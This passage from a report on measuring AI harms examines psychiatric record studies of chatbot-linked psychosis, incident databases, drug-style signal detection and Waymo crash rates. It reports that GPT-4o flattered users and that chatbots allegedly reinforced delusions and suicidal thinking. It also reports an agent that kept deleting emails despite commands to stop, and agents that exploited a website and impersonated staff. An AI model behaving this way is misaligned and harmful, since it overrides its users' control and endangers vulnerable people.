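ChatGPT was the documented product in 15 of the 28 cases, so a search for that name alone could have missed the other 13 (46%). The Danish search also included "chatbot", which would have found some such cases, but not a note that referred only to "Gemini" or "an AI".

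One clinician's experience suggests that the records may be missing cases for other reasons too. A Vanderbilt psychologist reported seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after sustained conversations with AI, according to *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* in Becker's Behavioral Health. That is a quarter of the number the researchers found in the whole system over more than three years. The psychologist may specialise in psychosis or ask about chatbots more often than colleagues do.

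The most striking result is that 17 of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 neutral users and 8 of the 28 patients with delusions about AI. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. This is plausible, since beliefs that are still forming may be easier to reinforce.

Recording habits could produce the same pattern. When someone first becomes psychotic, clinicians usually take a long history and ask what has changed. A patient who has had schizophrenia for 15 years has had far more appointments in which they might mention getting a recipe from ChatGPT, which would put them in the neutral group. Asking new and long-standing patients the same questions about chatbots would help separate the two explanations.

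A person having a first episode of psychosis may also have been unwell before it. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before. The raters judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases and had amplified existing symptoms in 18.

### Why 0.013% does not confirm OpenAI's figures

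Dividing 28 by 215,712 gives 0.013%. Bergson and colleagues write that this prevalence "converges with" OpenAI's estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The comparison is mistaken because the percentages have different numerators, denominators and periods.

Vanderbilt's figure is close to OpenAI's share of messages, but it measures the share of patients over 176 weeks (about 40 months). OpenAI's weekly share of users is a better match, and it is five times Vanderbilt's figure, even though psychosis should be much more common among psychiatric patients than among ordinary users. Counting users over the same period would widen the gap, unless the same people were affected every week.

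Despite the gap, the two figures could both be right because they count different things. OpenAI counts people who show such signs, whether or not ChatGPT has affected them. Vanderbilt's raters counted people with a diagnosis whom they judged to have been made worse by chatbot use, and they could count only cases that someone had written down.

The Vanderbilt denominator is also unclear. The results section gives 0.013% as a share of patients "receiving mental health care", and Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) describes the 215,712 the same way. But the discussion section calls the estimate "conditional on a patient receiving a psychosis diagnosis". If that meant a share of patients with psychosis, the denominator would have to be much smaller. For example, if 5% of the 215,712 had such a diagnosis, the 28 cases would be 0.26% of about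 10,800 patients, twenty times the published figure. The wording may mean only that a patient needed a diagnosis to count as a case, which would leave the 0.013% as a share of all mental health patients.

The Danish study shows how easily percentages can match by accident. It found 38 cases among 53,974 patients, or 0.07%, the same as OpenAI's figure for weekly users. But 27 of the 38 cases did not involve worsening delusions, and the study covered almost three years rather than a week. OpenAI's October 2025 post contains five different percentages between 0.01% and 0.15%, and any number from 0.005% to 0.3% is within a factor of two of at least one of them.

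A fairer comparison is between the two hospital studies. The 11 Danish patients with worsened delusions are 0.020% of the total, compared with 0.013% at Vanderbilt. With so few cases, chance alone could explain the difference. But the similarity is weak evidence of the true rate, because both figures leave out patients whose clinicians never heard about the chatbot or never mentioned it in a note.

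### Why the number of mentions rises

Entries about potentially harmful chatbot use in the Danish records increase over time. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among the staff who write the notes. If the share of clinicians who asked about chatbots rose from 10% to 30% while the number of harmed patients stayed the same, recorded cases would triple.

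Awareness may have affected what was recorded at Vanderbilt too. Psychiatric News reports that clinicians there searched the records after seeing more patients with AI-related delusions. Clinicians who have noticed a pattern tend to ask the next patient about it. A hospital where staff have noticed many cases is also more likely to produce a study, so its rate may be higher than at a hospital chosen at random.

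Bergson and colleagues note that clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model known for flattering users, but say their design cannot establish causation. The months after the release make up 57% of the study period, so 16 cases would have fallen in them if cases were spread evenly. Growing chatbot use could account for some of the other eight. In McBain and colleagues' surveys, the share of young Americans who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice rose from 13.1% in 2024 to 19.2% in 2025, though the wording of the question changed slightly. Also, only 15 of the 28 records name ChatGPT, the product that ran on GPT-4o, so at least nine of the 24 later records do not.

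New software can change what doctors' notes include even when patients and doctors' curiosity stay the same. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* compared visits with and without AI scribes, programs that listen to an appointment and draft the note. Notes from visits with a scribe included more neuropsychiatric symptoms. A scribe might also include a passing remark about ChatGPT that a busy doctor would have left out, so a hospital's recorded chatbot cases could rise within weeks of installing the software.

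Researchers could use neutral mentions of AI, such as notes about recipes and homework, as a partial check. If these increased as fast as notes about delusions, greater awareness or wider use would probably explain both. If notes about delusions increased faster, this would be harder to interpret, because news stories about "AI psychosis" prompt doctors to record that problem in particular.

### Better ways to record cases

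The most useful change would be to ask every new patient about chatbot use. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026), a review of patients' use of language models, notes that this is not yet a standard intake question. Patients seem unlikely to object, as 72% of respondents in the Polish survey thought physicians should ask about AI use before a visit.

At the Essen clinic, such a question gave the researchers the number of patients who used chatbots, which neither record study has. In follow-up questions, 121 of 197 users said they had turned to a chatbot in what they considered a personal crisis, and 82 of those 121 had not found it helpful. Those 82 people were not necessarily harmed, but they are an obvious group for a clinician to question further.

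Some patients will still not answer. In Essen, 236 of 1,048 skipped the main question. Diel and colleagues used age, sex and diagnosis to predict that 29.5% of them were users, almost the same share as among those who answered. That prediction cannot detect people who skipped the question out of embarrassment about their use. Records should also distinguish "asked, and does not use one" from "nobody asked", since a blank entry could otherwise mean either.

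Clinicians can ask about AI use more easily than about harm, because patients who have lost insight into their illness are unlikely to report harm. Clinicians would have to judge the effect themselves, preferably with information from a relative or the chat log.

Asking patients directly can also produce very different rates from searching the text of their records. In a small Nigerian audit, *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort*, clinicians asked 28 patients about stress related to AI. Three (11%) reported that their suicidal thoughts had worsened after chatbot conversations in which they felt rejected or dismissed. The Danish search found suicidal thoughts or questions about self-injury in six of 53,974 patients (0.011%). Different patients and definitions explain some of this thousandfold gap, and with only 28 patients, the Nigerian share could plausibly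 be from 4% to 27%. Even so, a gap that large is a reason to distrust low rates from records when clinicians didn't ask patients about AI.

A diagnostic code would let hospitals count cases without reading notes. Psychiatric Times (2025) argued that it was far too early to add chatbot-related diagnoses to the standard manuals, though not too early for clinicians to ask about chatbots when symptoms begin or worsen. A code for "chatbot-induced psychosis" would also force a doctor to decide on the cause, often at the first meeting. A safer code would record heavy chatbot use alongside the patient's diagnosis. Under either code, the count would start from zero, and its early growth would mostly reflect doctors learning to use the code.

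Wider search terms are easy to add but bring in more irrelevant notes. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, the preprint of the Vanderbilt study, lists "AI" among its keywords. In medical notes, "AI" can also mean aortic insufficiency, a heart condition, or an aromatase inhibitor, a cancer drug, and it may appear in a line saying that software drafted the note. A language model could classify notes by meaning instead, but the base-rate problem would return. With a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, it would wrongly flag about 1,070 of the 10.7 million Danish notes, six times as many as the original search found in total.

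Better searching also cannot recover what nobody wrote down. Under the low assumptions in the earlier table, raising the chance of a match from 55% to 95% would multiply the number of recorded cases by about 1.7, while raising the chance that chatbot use is mentioned from 20% to 90% would multiply it by 4.5.

Searching records from several hospitals would show whether Aarhus and Nashville are typical. South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust's *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users* describes a plan to count mentions of chatbots in anonymised records from a large London psychiatric service. The researchers will also review a set of records from people with psychosis for signs that chatbot use contributed to their symptoms. But pooling records will not remove the bias if clinicians at every hospital rarely ask about chatbots.

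Hospitals could measure the bias in their records by having half the clinics in a region, chosen at random, ask every patient about chatbots. The ratio of recorded cases between the two halves would show how many the usual practice misses. Researchers could also interview a random sample of patients whose notes never mention a chatbot. The Danish data include 53,848 such patients, so each person in a sample of 1,000 would represent about 54. Finding ten harmed patients in that sample would suggest that the search missed roughly 540, compared with the 38 it found.

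## Incident databases built from news and voluntary reports

Hospital records miss people who never see a psychiatrist, but some of those people end up in the news. Several public databases collect news stories about harm from AI. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, compiles with software. Both cover every kind of harm, from robotaxi crashes to suicides. Their totals are rising fast, but they depend on what journalists cover and what editors and software select, as well as on how many people are harmed.

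### How an event becomes an entry

Anyone can submit a source to the AI Incident Database. Most submissions are news articles, with some court filings, academic papers and social media posts. By spring 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, according to Mengesha and colleagues, and 123 named contributors had sent 84% of them. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read.

An editor then decides whether the source describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for this decision. Was there a specific event? Can the editor identify an AI system? Did the system help to produce the harm? Was there real harm, or a near miss in which something outside the system prevented harm? Is the evidence adequate? To decide whether the system helped to produce the harm, editors consider whether the harm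 would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They judge this from published sources and do not investigate, so an entry records an allegation.

If a source describes a danger but no specific event, the editor files it separately as an "issue". The editor groups all articles about one event under one incident number, along with later lawsuits and official inquiries. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* page lists six reports under Incident 1783, in which the parents of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon allege that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thinking before his death.

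AIM relies on language models for most of this work. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process that runs every day:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into an "event". AIM takes the events tagged with AI-related terms, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, in which AI has led to harm, or hazards, in which it plausibly could.
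3. The models label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label.
4. Another model reads three articles from prominent outlets and writes a title, a summary and details such as the type and severity of harm.
5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become a separate entry. A suicide, the parents' lawsuit and the trial could therefore produce three entries in AIM but only one in the AI Incident Database.

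### Totals and growth

In November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, up from 14,530 in the spring. Hazards made up 37% of the spring total. They include a German official's prediction that AI will eliminate 800,000 jobs over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts.

The AI Incident Database is much smaller. In mid-November, the newest entry on its home page was Incident 1828, but the actual number of entries may be slightly lower because editors sometimes merge duplicates. The numbering also shows how quickly editors add entries. The first two figures come from Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) and its February 2026 edition, and the May to July figure comes from the August 2026 edition. The other two follow from the gaps in the numbering.

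| Period | New incident numbers |
|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 |
| August to mid-November 2026 (three and a half months) | 210 |

Editors were adding entries about 80% faster in the latest period than a year earlier. The increase partly reflects what the editors chose to look for, though it may also reflect more harm. After seeing reports of manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local press and worked backwards through older stories. At least 15 of the 148 entries from May to July concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. That is more than the 11 entries worldwide that Atherton groups under chatbots and self-harm, violence or other personal risks.

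Entries also lag behind events. At least eight of those 11 chatbot entries concern events dated 2024 or 2025. A graph of entries by the date they were added would show a rise in chatbot harm in summer 2026, even though most of that harm happened earlier. A graph by event date would always show too few incidents in the most recent months, because editors would not have added them all yet.

AIM's long-run trend may mix two methods, because the OECD introduced the language models in November 2024 and is still relabelling older entries. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more media attention. Dividing by the amount of AI news partly corrects for press interest, but it gives a share of news coverage, not a rate of harm among users.

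### What one entry can stand for

In February 2026 AIM listed news coverage of the Danish study of psychiatric records as one incident, titled *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*. The study's 38 patients with potentially harmful chatbot use therefore add one to AIM's total, the same as an injury to a single person.

The entry also makes a stronger causal claim than the study. The study presented its cases only as compatible with harm, but the machine-written explanation for the label says that chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides".

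The AI Incident Database would normally classify such a study as an issue, because Atherton and McGregor's guide excludes studies that report a pattern without identifying individual events. That rule avoids counting 38 patients as one incident, but it leaves all 38 out of the incident count. The number of people affected also varies widely between incidents. Incident 1824 is a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people, while Incident 1482 involves one man in Washington state who was deceived by a scammer's imitation of his daughter's voice.

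Counting the people harmed instead of database entries can make the total depend heavily on a few entries. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The model found 12 matching entries for 2025 and estimated that they represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of that estimate came from two entries, one about OpenAI's figures on users with suicidal thoughts and one about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. Only six of the 12 entries described an individual case.

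### Which harms reach the databases

Harms usually enter either database through news coverage, so they must first interest a journalist. Few companies volunteer the information. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the involved companies' filings with the US securities regulator, and found that companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

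Press interest changes with time. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage while others shrink or come and go. If newspapers turn from facial recognition to newer stories about deepfakes, the number of entries about wrongful arrests can fall even if the police make just as many.

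Atherton and McGregor warn that wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reporting are probably overrepresented. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer dataset that draws on hundreds of millions of news articles in several languages, including large Chinese collections. This should reduce the bias towards English, but the dataset cannot capture events that the local press never covered.

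Slow and private harms are the hardest to find through news and voluntary reports. RiskNet treats an article as describing an incident only if it identifies a main actor, a type of event, an AI system, and a time or place. If a teenager's eating disorder worsens over months of chatbot use, there may be no dated event for a journalist to report. A family that is refused a loan because an algorithm penalises their postcode may not know an algorithm was involved.

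A famous case can then produce a surge of entries. One lawsuit leads to interviews, expert commentary and political hearings, and it prompts other families to come forward about earlier deaths. The comparison by Mengesha and colleagues shows how much of the apparent growth can come from repeated coverage:

| US chatbot and self-harm cases | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in AIM | 8 | 77 |
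| Individual cases in AIM after removing duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Individual cases in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 6 |

AIM's raw count rose almost tenfold, but the 77 entries for 2025 covered only three separate cases, with four people harmed. Both databases show three times as many separate cases in 2025 as in 2024. The numbers are so small that chance could explain the increase. Greater use of chatbots or more press interest could also explain it.

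### How well the databases agree

In the broadest comparison of coverage, Allmendinger and colleagues combined AIM, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, which covers "incidents and controversies". They used language models to discard AIM entries without actual harm and to merge records of the same event, which left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. One or both of the hand-edited databases contained 2,872 of these, and the other 6,129 (68%) came only from AIM.

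Using only the two hand-edited databases would therefore miss about two thirds of the combined list. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because the models were instructed to keep records separate when it was unclear whether they described the same event. Some of the 6,129 could be duplicates, especially where AIM covered a lawsuit long after the original harm. The combined list is far from complete, because all three databases depend heavily on the press and tend to miss the same events.

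Severity is harder to judge than the kind of risk or the company involved. Allmendinger and colleagues checked their main language model against a person on 100 incidents, and the two agreed almost perfectly on labels such as these (kappa 0.92). For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, two experts read the same reports of ten incidents and rated how serious each type of harm was. Their kappa was only 0.31, even with credit for near matches.

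Several language models agreed with the experts' final, negotiated ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. But that is a low standard, and ten incidents are too few to show whether the models are accurate. A graph of "severe" AI incidents could therefore change a lot if a different person or model rated the incidents.

### A method from drug regulators

Drug regulators have dealt with similar data for decades. Doctors and patients voluntarily report suspected side effects to them, and nobody knows what share of real cases gets reported. Aviation has the same problem. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), NASA states that the voluntary aviation safety reports it collects cannot be used to estimate how often problems occur or to establish a stable trend.

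Regulators therefore use the reports to look for unusual combinations of a drug and a side effect. One common measure, the reporting odds ratio, compares the mix of reports about one product with the mix for all others. An analyst could do the same for chatbots. The table shows an invented database of 1,000 reports.

| | Reports of delusions | Reports of other harms |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | a = 20 | b = 180 |
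| All other chatbots | c = 80 | d = 720 |

reporting odds ratio = (a/b) ÷ (c/d) = (20/180) ÷ (80/720) = 1

A ratio of 1 means that delusions are no more prominent among reports about chatbot X than among reports about the others. A higher ratio is a possible signal. Analysts also calculate a 95% interval, because a high ratio based on two or three reports could easily be due to chance:

95% interval = ratio × e^(±1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d))

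A typical screening rule flags a combination if it has at least three reports and the lower end of the interval is above 1. Here the interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.7, so the rule would not flag chatbot X.

### How publicity creates a signal

Suppose 2,000 users of chatbot X have developed delusions and 1% of these cases were reported, which gives the 20 reports in the table. A newspaper then runs a story about a man whose delusions grew during conversations with chatbot X. Other families recognise the pattern, and the share of cases reported rises to 3%. The number of people with delusions is still 2,000, but the database now contains 60 reports. The ratio rises to 3, with an interval from about 2.1 to 4.4, and the screening rule flags chatbot X.

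Publicity has this effect only if it changes some reports more than others:

| What changes | a | b | c | d | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 180 | 80 | 720 | 1 |
| Reports of delusions with chatbot X triple | 60 | 180 | 80 | 720 | 3 |
| All reports about chatbot X triple | 60 | 540 | 80 | 720 | 1 |
| Reports of delusions with every chatbot triple | 60 | 180 | 240 | 720 | 1 |
| Chatbot X improves, and reports of its other harms halve | 20 | 90 | 80 | 720 | 2 |

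Unlike raw counts, the ratio cancels out general publicity about a company or a type of harm. But news stories usually link a named chatbot to a particular harm, and the ratio does not cancel out publicity about that pairing. At least eight of the 11 chatbot entries that Atherton listed for May to July 2026 name ChatGPT or its GPT-4o model. ChatGPT has the most famous cases and a huge number of users, so the list cannot show whether it is more dangerous than its competitors.

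Publicity about one chatbot can also hide a real problem with another. Suppose a small chatbot, Y, accounts for 10 of the reports of delusions and 40 of the reports of other harms in the original table. Compared with all the other reports, its ratio is (10/40) ÷ (90/860), or about 2.4, and the screening rule flags it. After the story about chatbot X adds 40 reports of delusions to the comparison group, Y's ratio falls to about 1.7. The lower end of its interval drops below 1, so the rule no longer flags Y, even though nothing about Y has changed.

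The reporting odds ratio is calculated without the number of users, so a ratio of 3 does not mean that users of chatbot X are three times as likely to develop delusions. A chatbot that caused ten times as much of every kind of harm as its competitors could still have a ratio of 1. A chatbot can also look worse for delusions because it has become safer in other ways, as in the last row of the previous table.

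A signal is still a good reason to investigate. An analyst could first remove duplicates and recalculate the ratio using only reports that arrived before the news story. If the ratio was already 3, publicity from that story cannot explain it. The analyst could then check the reports for details that the press had not published and ask the provider how often the same pattern occurs in its chat logs. A ratio that rose only after the story would be weaker evidence, but it would not show that the chatbot was safe, since journalists sometimes write about a problem because it is real.

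The method would be harder to apply to the existing databases than to drug reports. Journalists and editors select the cases, and Atherton and McGregor warn that the number of entries for a company can reflect how many products it sells or how editors have tagged it. The OECD is developing an open submission process for AIM, its incident monitor. If the OECD asked everyone who submits a report for the product, the harm, the date and the reason for reporting, analysts could at least separate reports that followed a news story from the rest.

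### What the databases do well

One well-documented case is enough to show that a new kind of harm can happen, even without a denominator. In Incident 1542, a software agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta researcher's emails despite her commands to stop. In Incident 1828, agents operated by a safety-testing firm tried to exploit weaknesses in the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated staff. A provider that had not thought to look for such behaviour could use either case to write a case definition and search its own logs.

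The databases also preserve evidence. The AI Incident Database stores the text of its sources, and under its guide, editors should not paraphrase or tidy that text. It links company statements, court filings and official findings to the original event. Researchers can download dated copies of the whole database to check whether a later change in the count came from new events or from editing.

Finally, the databases can set a minimum count. Mengesha and colleagues call this a "hard lower bound", because the true number of harms cannot be smaller than the number recorded. The recorded number is a valid minimum only if it excludes duplicates, general articles and allegations that later prove false. The range of 10,014 to 110,025 cannot serve as a minimum because it is based on estimates. The six individual cases in the AI Incident Database are a better starting point. If matching them person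 by person with AIM's three cases showed that any of the three were new, the minimum would rise. The amount of overlap could also help estimate how many cases are missing from both databases.

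## Compulsory reports and known exposure, as with self-driving cars

Voluntary databases list the harms that journalists and contributors happen to notice. US law requires companies to report serious crashes involving self-driving cars, and the operator Waymo also publishes how many miles its cars drive. Anyone can divide the crashes by the miles and compare the rate with that of human drivers. The comparison is good evidence about injuries, but it does not yet settle how often the cars are involved in deaths.

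### What companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, issued its Standing General Order in 2021 and has amended it three times. The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some places, as in a robotaxi. A Level 2 driver-assistance system can steer, brake and accelerate, but a human has to watch the road throughout. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the thresholds that have applied since June 2025:

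| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, or anyone taken to hospital | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| An airbag deploys in any vehicle | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or similar road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
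| Any vehicle needs towing | Report within five days | No report for this alone |
| Property damage above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report for this alone |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report for this alone |

A crash counts if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. The company does not have to decide whether the system caused the crash. Its duty to report starts when it hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit. It can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for late, incomplete or untruthful reports.

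Before June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact involving an automated car. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined 736 crashes of automated cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged 78% too minor for a reasonable person to have reported to the police. A graph of raw reports would therefore tend to fall in mid-2025, when this requirement ended, even if the cars drove as before. Duplicates also inflated the total, with 1,692 records for 977 incidents.

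### Driver assistance without mileage

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) estimates that 43 manufacturers will submit about 3,704 reports of driver-assistance crashes a year. Most past reports concerned Tesla, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to a higher risk per mile. Testing that explanation would require knowing how many miles each manufacturer's customers drove with the system on, which NHTSA's reporting order does not require manufacturers to report.

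Manufacturers also differ in the share of crashes they detect. A car with a mobile connection can alert its maker when an airbag deploys, while the maker of an unconnected car may depend on a complaint or a news story. Suppose two manufacturers each have 1,000 reportable crashes, but one learns of 90% of them and the other learns of 30%. The first will file three times as many reports, although its cars are no more dangerous.

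The reports can be hard to interpret too. NHTSA found that companies had labelled some driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa. Companies may also ask the agency to keep parts of a report confidential, including the written account of the crash.

Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and location. In May 2026, NHTSA declined to add mileage to the order, which it will keep unchanged while it works on permanent regulations. It regards the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare technologies, and can request mileage during an investigation. This approach is reasonable for finding a faulty sensor, since a few clear reports may be enough. But the public can calculate crash rates only for companies that volunteer their mileage, and Teoh and colleagues found usable figures only from Waymo.

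### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's own analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its method comes from papers its researchers published in a peer-reviewed journal, including Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles.

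| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Rate ratio (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.05 (0.01–0.15) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.18 (0.15–0.21) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 0.18 (0.15–0.23) |

The rate ratio is Waymo's rate divided by the human rate, so 0.18 means 82% fewer crashes. The intervals here are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes and treat the human benchmark as exact, so they cover only chance variation. The result for serious injuries is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance.

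The size of the reduction depends on how Waymo builds the human benchmark:

- **Road type.** The benchmark uses police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates, and leaves out freeways.
- **Location.** Waymo weights the human crash rate in each small area by the share of its own miles driven there. If it drove 80% of its miles downtown, where people have six crashes per million miles, and 20% in suburbs where they have two, the benchmark would be 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2.
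- **Unreported crashes.** NHTSA estimates that people do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo therefore divides the police figure for injury crashes by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction the ratio for injuries would be about 0.26. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to its cars.
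- **Unit.** Waymo counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. The average police-reported crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of crashes by everyone's miles would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

The benchmark cannot account for some factors that affect crash rates, such as time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the human mileage data are annual averages and do not show when people drove.

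### An outside check

Teoh and colleagues accounted for unreported crashes by removing Waymo's minor crashes instead of raising the human crash figure. They read the account of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, leaving aside damage to expensive sensors. When they were unsure, they kept the crash.

That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (95% interval 0.25–0.40). For crashes with nonfatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11–0.32). Waymo's overall rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. For crashes involving cyclists, the ratio was 1.19, but the interval was wide (0.38–3.69) because there were only three such crashes. Waymo's larger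 dataset has nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected.

The two analyses differ most in their crash rates for human drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes would raise the 1.27 to about 1.87. Most of the remaining gap probably arises because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. The rate for Waymo's cars is 0.67, which is 90% below Waymo's benchmark and 64% below 1.87. The evidence that the cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers is strong, but the size of the reduction depends partly on which streets are the right comparison.

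Insurance claims offer another check, because they don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with people driving recent models, it had 86% and 90% fewer, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference. These comparisons still depend on Waymo's own mileage figures.

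### Criticism and replies

Streetsblog USA (2026) argued that human drivers set far too low a standard. The human figures include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Teoh and colleagues agree that doing better than those figures does not make a fleet "safe". Waymo replies that it is measuring the change from current conditions, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Without that mileage, an analyst cannot calculate their crash rate.

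Another objection is that many of the Waymos that crashed were empty, so they had no occupant to injure. This was true in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept. Waymo points out that its analysis counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. Since airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes, empty cars are unlikely to explain most of the reduction.

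The comparison also counts crashes regardless of fault. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed Waymo's 45 most serious crashes over several months and found that the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened when a wheel came off. Counting every crash avoids disputes over blame, but it also counts a crash against a car that was hit while waiting at a red light.

Hawkins (2026) reported that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. For example, a crash rate would not include a robotaxi that delayed an ambulance without hitting anything. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars travel only on city roads the company has mapped. The results are therefore weak evidence about safety on rural roads or in snow, and no evidence about other companies' cars. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS's president called Waymo's cars safer than human drivers "on a limited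 scale".

### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Americans then had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet can rule out a higher rate than that, with 95% confidence, only after driving this far without a death:

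3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to drive 275 million miles. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace its total would have passed 275 million in July.

But some crashes during those miles were fatal. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. That September in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and a second car then struck and killed the rider. Neither account suggests that the Waymo was to blame, but the human benchmark also includes crashes in which the driver was blameless, so a fair comparison has to count both.

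Each fatal crash raises the number of miles required, which also depends on the benchmark. RAND's figure counts deaths on all US roads, including freeways. The data from Teoh and colleagues give about 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles driven by humans in Waymo's cities, excluding freeways. That rate is higher than RAND's partly because one death can involve several vehicles. It also matches the way Waymo counts its own crashes.

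| Fatal crashes involving the fleet | Miles needed at RAND's rate of 1.09 | Miles needed at the local rate of 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 285 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 351 million |

Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes. Its category for serious injury or death contains about three crashes through June 2026, so at most three of those were fatal. The category leaves out any crash for which Waymo could not get a police report. With two fatal crashes, 271.3 million miles falls slightly short of the 285 million needed even at the more favourable local rate. At that human rate, the fleet would have been in about six fatal crashes, and there would be about a 6% chance of two or fewer.

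The evidence therefore suggests that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but does not establish this by the usual standard. Waymo also considers its mileage too low to draw a conclusion about deaths. At its recent pace, it would have reached about 355 million miles by the end of November. That would be enough to meet the standard, using the local rate for human drivers, if its cars had still been involved in no more than three fatal crashes. The result would cover both old and new software, and a new version could be better or worse than the average.

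### Reporting duties for general-purpose AI

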